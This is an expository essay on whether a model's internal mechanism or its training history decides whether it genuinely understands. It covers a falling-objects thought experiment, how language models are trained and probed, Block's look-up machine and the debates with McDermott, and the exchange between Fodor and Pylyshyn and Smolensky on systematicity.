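# Does internal mechanism or training history determine whether a model genuinely understands?

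## What is being asked, and how language models are made

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists all ask whether an artificial system can understand something, such as a language, a disease or the motion of a falling stone, and what that would take. Large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, have made the question practical, since doctors, lawyers and students now turn to them for answers. Good answers alone do not settle it, because two systems can give the same answers while working differently inside, and even systems that work alike may have acquired their abilities in different ways.

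Four positions dominate the debate. On the ability view, understanding depends on what a system can do across a wide enough range of situations, however it does it. On the inner-organisation view, understanding depends on the procedures and representations that produce the behaviour. A representation is an inner state that is about something, can be wrong about it, and plays its part in the system because of the information it carries. On the history view, a system's states must have come about in the right way, through contact, selection or learning, before they mean anything or amount to understanding. The philosopher John Searle, best known for the Chinese room thought experiment, held that running a program is never enough for understanding.

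### Two ways to predict a fall

An invented case shows why people who agree on the facts can still disagree about understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observations, with an entry for one second, another for two, and so on. It gives the right distance for 83% of the inputs on a test. EQUATION calculates d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is distance, t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For a fall of three seconds it gives roughly 44 metres. EQUATION scores only 76% on the same test because the formula leaves out air resistance, which slowed the real objects recorded in the table.

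Two imaginary scientists now argue over which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it scores higher. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its insides capture something about how the distances arise, which the table leaves at best implicit. Running the test again or opening the machines will not settle the argument, because they agree on the scores and both know what is inside. They disagree about how performance relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks performance constitutes understanding, wholly or in part, while Dr Decode thinks it is only evidence of understanding, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

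The same gap appears whenever a machine takes a test designed for people. Examiners treat a high mark on the American bar exam as good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because in graduates a high mark tends to accompany relevant knowledge, experience and skill. GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, scored in the top 10%. As Chen and colleagues point out, it had no legal experience, and it may lack the ability to generalise that the exam detects in humans. Anyone who treats the mark only as evidence of understanding therefore needs a separate argument that it is also evidence when a model earns it.

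Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, illustrate the point with a doctor who has consulted a model about a puzzling patient. A model can score 95% on a diagnostic benchmark while relying heavily on shortcuts. Nor can the doctor simply check how the model did on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. Queloz and Beckmann argue that she needs something that persists from old cases to new ones, and that finding it means looking at the model's internal process. The argument is good, but it does not establish the inner-organisation view, because someone who holds the ability view can accept all of it and treat the internal process as excellent evidence of what the model will be able to do next.

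### A map of the possible answers

Chen and colleagues sort accounts of understanding into two families. Model-based accounts, which correspond to the inner-organisation view, locate understanding in a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties. They favour EQUATION because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, and LOOK-UP does not. Ability-based accounts locate understanding in performance, but they can also favour EQUATION. If both systems are asked about a fall of 2.37 seconds, a time missing from the table, LOOK-UP returns nothing, while EQUATION gives about 27.5 metres. Someone who counts handling new cases as part of the relevant ability will therefore prefer EQUATION without examining how either system works. The two families can thus reach the same verdict for different reasons, and the choice between them affects the verdict only when a system's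 behaviour and its mechanism support different conclusions.

Both families have problems. An internal property may go unused. If brain scans showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but that person kept misapplying it, few would credit them with understanding it. And we only ever observe performance on a finite sample of cases. EQUATION's success with objects in a vacuum could support the claim that it understands falling objects in general, or only the much narrower claim that it understands medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

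One can add requirements to either core account, including one about history, or etiology. Suppose an image classifier sorts a photograph into "class 949", a label that doesn't reveal what the class contains. Under a history requirement, one must ask what the training photographs showed and what the people who labelled them were referring to. The answer to both questions is strawberries. A second example, which is harder to dismiss, involves an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Another person, also called Alex, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but the system has never met her. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands the first Alex but not the second is giving weight to history, since nothing in the system's present state distinguishes the two.

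A history requirement gives a mixed result in the falling-objects example. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, they tie it to real falls, including the effects of air resistance, but then it is about those particular falls and hardly about gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from. Two people with opposite intuitions about LOOK-UP and EQUATION may be imagining different histories for them.

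The other added requirement is subjective experience. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not experienced love, not that she misuses the word. However, this requirement does not readily settle whether LOOK-UP and EQUATION understand, and there is no widely accepted way to measure experience.

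An account of understanding can combine several requirements. For instance, Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, a stable link between that model and the thing it concerns, and reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding because what they grasp is only weakly unified.

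Chen and colleagues advise specifying three things before arguing: the system, the target, and the notion of understanding, including any added requirements. They don't defend any one account of understanding. "Do language models understand language?" might be about a whole class of designs, one trained model, a trained model with access to tools, or a model and its human user together. The human parallels are a species, a graduate, a graduate with pencil and paper, and a scientific community, and nobody would expect one answer to cover them all. The target matters too, since a system may understand English syntax but not the meanings of English words. Specifying the system and the target removes many disputes, but not the one between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who already agree on both and disagree about the notion of understanding. Chen and colleagues think the right answer depends on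 which account one adopts, and that an explicit account can resolve such a dispute because it settles whether a score constitutes understanding or is only evidence for it.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

Philosophers usually explain understanding by contrasting it with knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) collects the standard examples. A person can know a single fact, such as that it is raining, just by opening her eyes, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding requires grasping how things are connected. Suppose a reliable source tells someone that the moon's gravitational pull causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but Duncan Pritchard argues that we would expect her to keep asking questions until she sees how the cause and the effect are related.

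"Seeing" and "grasping" are metaphors, and many writers try to replace them with something one could check. The most popular candidate is an ability to deal with changes. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Woodward (1997) says that a good explanation lets one answer "what if things had been different" questions, a phrase many later writers use. Such an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the starting conditions had changed. By this measure LOOK-UP does badly, whereas the formula in EQUATION gives distances for times that nobody measured and, with the moon's weaker gravity in place of g, for a fall on the moon.

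The criterion does not settle whether the ability view or the inner-organisation view is right, although both sides appeal to it. One can equally say that understanding is the ability to answer such questions or that it is having something like a map of what depends on what, from which the answers follow. Stephen Grimm, who co-wrote the framework above, describes such maps, whose values the mind can vary.

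Philosophers were also debating whether history matters to understanding before language models existed. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone reading a history of the Comanche people that is full of errors. By sheer luck, the reader's dyslexia turns every error into a truth. Kvanvig holds that the reader can still understand the subject if the resulting picture is accurate and fits the reader's evidence. Pritchard holds that understanding also requires a reliable source or method, though he allows some luck, such as happening to consult the one honest source among many bad ones. They disagree about whether understanding must be acquired reliably, whereas the history view of machines usually concerns a more basic question, whether a system's states are about anything at all. Kvanvig's reader already knows what "Comanche" refers to, so one could agree with Kvanvig about luck and still hold that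 history determines what a state is about.

### How a language model is made and run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each assigned a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sporting equipment, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. A second component of the layer then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming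 next. A selection rule picks a token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

A language model computes with two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. The weights, of which a large model has billions, determine how the model turns input into output. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, says that overlooking this difference causes a common confusion. A chatbot that seems to remember its user has not changed its weights during the conversation. Either the earlier exchanges are still part of its input, or the surrounding product has stored notes and added them to the input.

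The weights start out random. In pre-training, the model processes enormous quantities of text and learns to predict each token from those before it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible as

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of preceding tokens the model uses, and Θ stands for all the weights. P is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual tokens more probable. SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code. The formula doesn't specify how the model should make its predictions. Training keeps whatever raises L, which includes both remembering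 a passage and working out the answer.

Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. To turn it into one, developers post-train it, first on examples of instructions with good responses. They then collect human judgements of its outputs and train it towards the kind that people prefer. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. Lin notes that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it does more than filter the output of an unchanged model.

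Language models reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, but according to Lin, most of what they write recombines patterns learned from many sources. That leaves open whether, on a given task, a model's weights implement something closer to a LOOK-UP (a store of remembered cases, though not literally a table) or something closer to an EQUATION (a formula). The answer may vary from task to task within one model.

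Once training is over, a model's history affects what it computes only through its weights. A second model with the same design and the same weights would assign the same probabilities to every possible text, even if its weights had come about by chance. The two models could still differ in what they understand if understanding depends on training history.

### Looking inside

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its activations, which is more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, but it is hard to work out what they represent. Researchers look first for features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to some property or thing. One team found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active across languages, paraphrases and pictures. Researchers look for directions because single artificial neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. According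 to the superposition hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists among the field's core concepts, networks represent more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations without changing the model. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe on the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing activations or weights and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. When they pushed a model's activations along the Golden Gate direction, it began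 to bring up the bridge repeatedly.

Queloz and Beckmann recount an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues that shows how these tools bear on understanding. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman thirty weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and had it name one other symptom to ask about. It named visual disturbances, as a doctor might. It could have produced this answer from words that often occur together in medical texts, or by way of the diagnosis, preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. The researchers traced which features had activated which others and found a path running through features for preeclampsia. When they suppressed those features, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis, a bile duct disorder. The tracing reconstructs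 the model's computation only approximately and covers a single prompt. It is good evidence that the diagnosis helped produce this answer, but much weaker evidence about how the model would answer for other patients.

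## The view that the right behaviour is enough, and Block's look-up machine

People argued for the ability view before language models existed. On this view, the preeclampsia features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku matter only as a sign of how well the model will do with other patients.

### Judging machines as we judge people

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes what we now call the Turing test if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as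 "a summer's day", and the writer answers that it wouldn't scan.

Turing claimed less for his test than people often suppose. He did not make passing a requirement for thinking, because he thought a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it failed. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, quoted in McDermott's *On the Claim That a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2013), he said that asking whether a machine can pass is not the same as asking whether machines think, but is "near enough for our present purposes".

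One might object that a machine could produce all the right words without thinking. Turing answered that the same doubt arises about other people. We do not observe their thoughts, but credit them with thinking because of what they say and do, and it seems unfair to ask more of a machine.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a kind of proof from machines that they never demand from people. But it concerns our evidence for understanding and leaves open what understanding is. Our evidence about people also goes beyond conversation. Other people have brains like ours and learnt to speak much as we did, so we can reasonably suppose that their words come about as ours do. We lack that extra support when a machine gives good answers.

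### Understanding as something one can do

Two philosophers of Turing's time gave a different reason for looking to behaviour, based on what we mean by words like "understand". In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to continue a series of numbers. The pupil may exclaim "Now I understand!" when a formula comes to mind, but this could happen without his having any idea how to apply it. A picture or a feeling of insight could also occur to him without his understanding the series. We say that he understands if he can continue the series correctly. Wittgenstein also wrote that, in a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use, which suggests that someone who has mastered the use of a word understands it. He did not offer this as a theory of machines, and philosophers still disagree about how far he would have applied it to them.

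Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), argued against the idea that a performance is clever because a hidden act of thinking precedes it. That act could itself be clever or stupid, so it would need another act of thinking before it, and so on forever. For Ryle, calling someone intelligent is like calling a glass brittle. We mean that the glass would break easily if struck, and we aren't naming a hidden cause of its breaking. When we judge a performance intelligent, he wrote, we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents".

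Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), gives a more exact list of the abilities involved, which examiners can test. Someone who understands why the tides rise can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can conclude from the moon's pull that there will be tides, and can give the moon's pull as the reason for them. She can also reason in both directions about similar cases, such as a planet with two moons. Someone who merely knows the cause may be able to do none of this.

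### Treating a system as a thinker

The philosopher Daniel Dennett extended this approach to beliefs and desires. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we suppose that she wants to catch the bus and predict that she will wave to the driver. Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. We could in principle predict the same movements from the physics of her body, but nobody could do the calculation. He held that if treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour reliably and in many different situations, then it really has those beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way.

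van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply a relaxed version of this idea to chatbots. They complain that critics who deny models "real" understanding seldom explain what it would be. We attribute understanding to people because doing so makes their behaviour intelligible and helps us deal with them, and we can have the same reason with a model. A user who thinks that a chatbot has confused two drugs knows what to type next, whereas a printout of its activations would be no help. For landing a rover on Mars, on the other hand, physics serves us better than talk of what the rover wants. They add that scientists may have reasons to avoid such talk even where users find it helpful, since a scientific explanation must also fit with other theories, including those about brains.

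Unlike the ability view, their account makes attributing understanding depend on how useful it is to us, not on whether the system actually has mental states. Usefulness varies with people's purposes, so a customer and an engineer could both be right when one says that a model understands and the other says that it does not. On the ability view, one of them must be wrong, because what the model can do is the same for both.

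Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a stricter version called interpretationism, which holds that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. Coding agents, which use a language model for programming tasks with many steps, seem to fit this description well. They divide a task into parts, write code, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. We naturally describe such an agent as believing that the fault is in a particular file and wanting the tests to pass.

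However, the agent's goals come from the user's instructions, and a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. That makes it hard to find one set of goals that explains everything the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or whether a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variation. An interpretationist would try to settle this by studying the model's behaviour under many more prompts, and would not need to examine its internal mechanism.

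### Block's machine

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone could never settle such a question. The paper is about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, but its argument applies equally to understanding. The Turing test relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately with ELIZA, his very simple program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. Judges might also reject a truly intelligent machine because of its odd style. Block therefore strengthens the view he wants to attack by removing the judge's verdict from the definition of intelligence and granting, for the sake of argument, that we can say what makes a reply sensible.

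Block also bases the view on what a system can say rather than what it is inclined to say, since someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid can still be intelligent. On the improved view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

Block then describes a machine that has this capacity. Suppose conversations last at most an hour. A person can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team, working for a very long time, lists all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible and stores the list in the machine. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it finds the conversations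 that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints the fourth. In a neater version, the programmers store a branching tree with just one reply to each thing the person might type.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything the person might type, so by the improved definition it is intelligent. Yet it only matches strings of letters and copies out what comes next. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system that produces it.

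Block concludes only that at least one kind of inner working is not good enough for intelligence. This leaves room for intelligent beings that work differently from us. If we met Martians who talked, traded and made films as well as we do, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent just because they reasoned by quite different methods. Block also thinks the argument extends beyond conversation. An intelligent being could have eyes that send its brain pictures made of a fixed number of black and white dots. A finite table could then in principle cover everything it might see in an hour, and programmers could list a suitable movement for each case.

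One objection is that Block is merely giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn this, we stop taking his play as a sign of genius, and nobody would accuse us of changing the meaning of "genius", because we already accept that the method behind a performance can make it misleading.

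### The size of the table

A short calculation shows how large such a table would be. Suppose there are 50,000 possible tokens and the whole conversation is 100 tokens long, which is only a few sentences. The number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if we could store one string on each atom, we would need about 10³⁹⁰ universes.

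Most of these strings are gibberish, but the machine can't leave them all out, because the person is free to type gibberish and it must still respond sensibly. The tree version needs only one reply to each thing the person might type, but if the person types half the tokens, that still leaves 50,000⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 10²³⁵. McDermott gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom, so the entries would not fit even at one per cubic Planck length.

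The trouble is that the number of possible strings grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Each extra token multiplies the number by 50,000, and doubling the length squares it. At just 17 tokens, there are about as many strings as atoms in the observable universe. Block's rough estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

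An obvious reply is that we should not worry about an impossible machine. Shieber calculated from the limits on storing and communicating information that no memorising machine could pass a Turing test lasting more than a few seconds, and *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) explains the calculation. If he is right, anything that passes a longer test must work in some other way.

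Block grants that the table is enormous but denies that this helps his opponents, because they are proposing an account of what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, we couldn't conceive of a system that had this capacity but lacked intelligence, and we seem able to. Block speculates that the table might fit in a universe where matter is infinitely divisible, but his argument doesn't depend on whether the table is physically possible.

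The impossibility does help someone who makes the weaker claim that, in our universe, anything that passes a long enough test understands. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, think that Turing claimed no more than this. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sets out an argument that could support the weaker claim. The size of a table that passes the test grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To explain how a program could pass with a reasonable amount of memory, we would have to suppose that it has representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting, but is reluctant to conclude that efficiency is what separates a system with a mind from one without.

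If the argument works, good behaviour in a small enough machine is excellent evidence of understanding, because it is excellent evidence of concepts and reasoning inside the machine. But this does not answer Block, who can say that his look-up table lacks both.

Much the same holds for real language models. SmolLM3's 11.2 trillion training tokens contain at most 11.2 trillion different passages of 100 tokens, since each passage must start at one of those tokens. That is about 10¹³ out of 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings. A model that can talk sensibly with strangers about whatever they bring up cannot, in general, be recalling whole conversations. But it could still combine memorised fragments with shortcuts. Block suggests that a smaller set of stored conversations, with some of ELIZA's tricks added, might do as well as most people. McDermott finds this far-fetched, since nobody has produced tricks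 that come close, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they exist. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, also hold that memorisation alone cannot explain everything models do. Yet they warn that inputs and outputs are not enough to show which mechanism connects them, so ruling out the table does not tell us what a model does instead.

Dennett tried to build the point about size into the definition. Responding to Block at a conference in 1978, he proposed that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the work required. This excludes the table and so addresses Block's conceptual point, but it gives up the claim that the capacity is enough. Two machines could give the same replies, and only one would count as intelligent, because of how each produced them. Block adds that the condition may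 not exclude enough. He imagines a computer that imitates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in her body. Each further minute of conversation takes about as much work as the last, so the work doesn't grow exponentially, yet Block thinks that the computer is calculating paths and not doing philosophy. This example is less convincing than the table, because the computer does a vast amount of processing that follows everything happening in her brain. Block also admits that he gives only part of an argument for his verdict.

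### Does understanding cover unlimited cases?

Descartes had already suggested another way to tell a machine from a thinker. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* quotes, he calls reason a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each particular action. A defender of the ability view can make a similar argument about Block's table. Someone who understands addition can add numbers of any size, including ones nobody has added before, and Wittgenstein's pupil can keep extending his series. Block's table covers only an hour of conversation, so perhaps the machine never had the ability.

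Block replies that people run out too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. The defender will answer that only death, boredom and limited memory stop us, and that our grasp of the language has no such limit. Linguists often talk this way about our ability to understand sentences of any length. Block welcomes this answer because it separates a person's grasp of language from her memory and motivation, then says what that grasp could do if her memory and motivation were improved. That describes how she works inside, so a pure ability view cannot use the answer, even though it does distinguish people from the table.

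LOOK-UP returned nothing for a fall of 2.37 seconds, but Block's machine has a sensible reply to any question that fits within its hour. Block can also remove the time limit by imagining programmers who keep adding to the stored conversations forever, without ever seeing what the person types.

Hills's list of abilities suggests a better defence. The machine can print a correct explanation of the tides and the right answer about a planet with two moons, but it can print a conclusion without drawing it. If the abilities on the list are abilities to reason, the machine lacks them and Hills's account survives. But this defence relies on reasoning being a process inside a system, so two systems that give the same replies could differ in whether they reason.

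### Did the table's authors do the understanding?

When Block's machine makes a pun, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation. Block himself says that all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. One could object that if the replies always have an intelligent author, then perhaps good behaviour is a reliable sign of understanding, and we only need to be careful about whose understanding it is.

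This has some merit as a defence of the Turing test, but it does not help the ability view. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly while the programmers have the understanding, so a system can have the capacity without the understanding, as Block said. Block also holds that the machine would be exactly as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with nobody having thought of any of the replies, because he objects to how the machine works, whatever its history.

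In his reply to Block's central argument, McDermott gives more weight to the people who wrote the table. He argues that if an actor takes the Turing test through a computer, pretending to be Aunt Bertha, this is cheating, because the judge is talking to the actor. It is still cheating if a crowd of actors records a reply to everything the judge might type next and the machine plays back the right recording. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually a whole conversation ahead. The delay would get longer, but the judge would still be receiving the actors' thoughts. McDermott concludes that a table written by thinking beings merely passes on their thoughts and should not count as a contestant.

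McDermott then describes a table that no thinking being wrote. He starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to talk as she would for an hour, and assumes, as much of cognitive science does, that such a program might have beliefs and thoughts. Programmers routinely use software that speeds up a program by working out some of its results in advance. McDermott applies this technique repeatedly. For every message the judge might send first, the software computes and stores the model's reply, then does the same for every possible second message, and so on. The original program might store once that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb. In the final version, that fact appears only as the answer "Herb" in the huge number of places where the judge asks for his name. The result is equivalent to Block's table. McDermott argues that, because the replies never change, there is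 no step at which the program plausibly stops being intelligent, so we cannot simply dismiss the idea that the table is intelligent.

This reply meets Block's conceptual point, because it challenges his claim that the table obviously lacks intelligence. But a long series of small changes can remove a property without any one step removing it, just as someone can go bald one hair at a time. McDermott also calls the steps mindless, yet to store the model's reply to a message, the software has to work out what that reply would be, which seems to require running the model on the message. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) makes a related point, that a huge look-up table feels like cheating because it already contains the results of all the real computation. If running the model amounts to thinking, then the thinking took place while the software was building the table, and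 the finished table only reproduces its results. McDermott disqualified the actors' table for this reason, and it is hard to see why his own should be treated differently.

So Block's example still counts against the claim that the right behaviour is all there is to understanding, but we learn much less from it about what else a system needs. Block says that his machine lacks "richness" in how it processes information. He suggests that richness may have to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, though he says he wishes he could say more.

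## The view that inner organisation decides: explicit symbols or learned structure

Block said little about the "richness" that his look-up machine lacks, but anyone who holds the inner-organisation view has to say more. An older answer is that a system must work with explicit symbols, as a conventional computer program does. Researchers who study trained networks also accept structure that nobody wrote into the system, provided it connects things in the right way and the system uses it.

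### Thinking with symbols

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the best-known statement of the symbolic answer in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They had written some of the earliest AI programs and wanted to describe what such programs had in common with people. Their physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, alter, copy and destroy those expressions. The symbols are physical patterns, such as charges in a computer's memory. An expression designates an object if it lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a chess program's record of the white queen's position lets the program choose a move that depends on where the queen is. Some expressions designate the system's own processes, which the system can carry out, as a computer does when it runs a stored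 program.

Newell and Simon hypothesised that physical symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Anything generally intelligent would turn out, on analysis, to be such a system, and any large enough system of this kind could be organised to be generally intelligent. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and accepted that evidence could prove it false.

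The claim of sufficiency is weaker than it sounds, because it commits Newell and Simon only to the view that someone could reprogram a large enough computer to be intelligent. Almost any general-purpose computer is a physical symbol system, even one running a small version of Block's table. Having symbols is therefore not by itself the richness Block was looking for, though it might be part of it. The claim of necessity is stronger, since it implies that human brains are symbol systems too.

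### John loves Mary

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the most influential argument that human minds work with structured symbols. The paper attacked connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Today's language models descend from such networks. Both sides agreed that minds contain representations, but disagreed about whether those representations have parts arranged like the words in a sentence.

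Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and we don't meet native English speakers who understand only one of these sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and point out that phrasebook knowledge lacks it. A tourist can memorise the Italian for "John loves Mary" without knowing how to say "Mary loves John".

They explain systematicity by supposing that the thought that John loves Mary has separate parts for John, for loving and for Mary. A mind that can put these parts together in one order has what it needs to put them together in the other. A network could instead use one unit for the whole thought that John loves Mary and another for the whole thought that Mary loves John. An engineer could just as easily include only one of these units, so this kind of network doesn't explain why people can always think both thoughts. The same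 goes for inference. Someone who can conclude "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can do the same with any other pair of statements.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could contain units that together behave like symbols with parts, but say that the network would then merely be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a "language of thought" out of units, they have no alternative to the symbolic theory.

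Systematicity seems close to what we mean by understanding a sentence, as opposed to repeating it. But systematic behaviour doesn't prove that a system has structured representations. Block's machine replies sensibly to both sentences about John and Mary because its programmers stored replies to both. Symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could write a symbolic program that accepts "John" before "loves" but rejects "Mary" there. Whether a system is a symbolic program or a network, we still have to explain why it treats its parts uniformly.

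### Smolensky's reply

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a network can combine parts without storing them as separate symbols. His method, the tensor product, gives each person and each role a vector, then multiplies each person's vector by the vector for their role.

Suppose that John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), while the role of lover is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of beloved is (0.8, −0.6). To make John the lover, the network multiplies each number in John's vector by each number in the lover vector. This gives a grid of four numbers, written here with a semicolon between the rows. It does the same for Mary as the beloved and adds the two grids:

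(0.6, 0.8; 1.2, 1.6) + (2.4, −1.8; 0.8, −0.6) = (3, −1; 2, 1)

To recover the lover, the network multiplies each row of the grid by the lover vector, entry by entry, and adds the products. The top row gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and the bottom row gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is John's vector again. (The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length 1.) Encoding "Mary loves John" in the same way as the first sentence gives a different grid, (2.6, 1.8; 2.2, −0.4). A network that can represent either thought in this way can represent the other, but no single number in either grid stands for John.

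Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John's vector is not really present in the grid. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page and can have effects of its own, whereas the network has to extract John from the grid. The objection is not very persuasive, because the network's next layer can extract John with a single set of weights, and later processing can then depend on who the lover is. Smolensky also held that symbolic rules describe such a network only approximately, so it is not simply a symbolic program running on unusual hardware.

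Other defenders of networks thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had misidentified the disagreement. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had often tried to build structured representations into their networks, so structure could not be what divided the two sides. Several more such models followed, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) argued that it was generally unclear whether they met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Smolensky had shown that a network could represent structure if somebody designed it to, but not that a network would learn to do so from examples.

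### Variables that nobody programmed

There is now good evidence that one large language model did learn something of the kind. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it short puzzles such as

dog cup dog / tree nine tree / lamp fish …

The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "lamp". Other puzzles followed the rule ABB, as in "dog cup cup", which would make the answer "fish". The researchers picked the words at random, so the model couldn't rely on having seen them together before. It answered 95% of the puzzles correctly. Psychologists had earlier tested seven-month-old infants on patterns like these and took the results as evidence that people process symbols.

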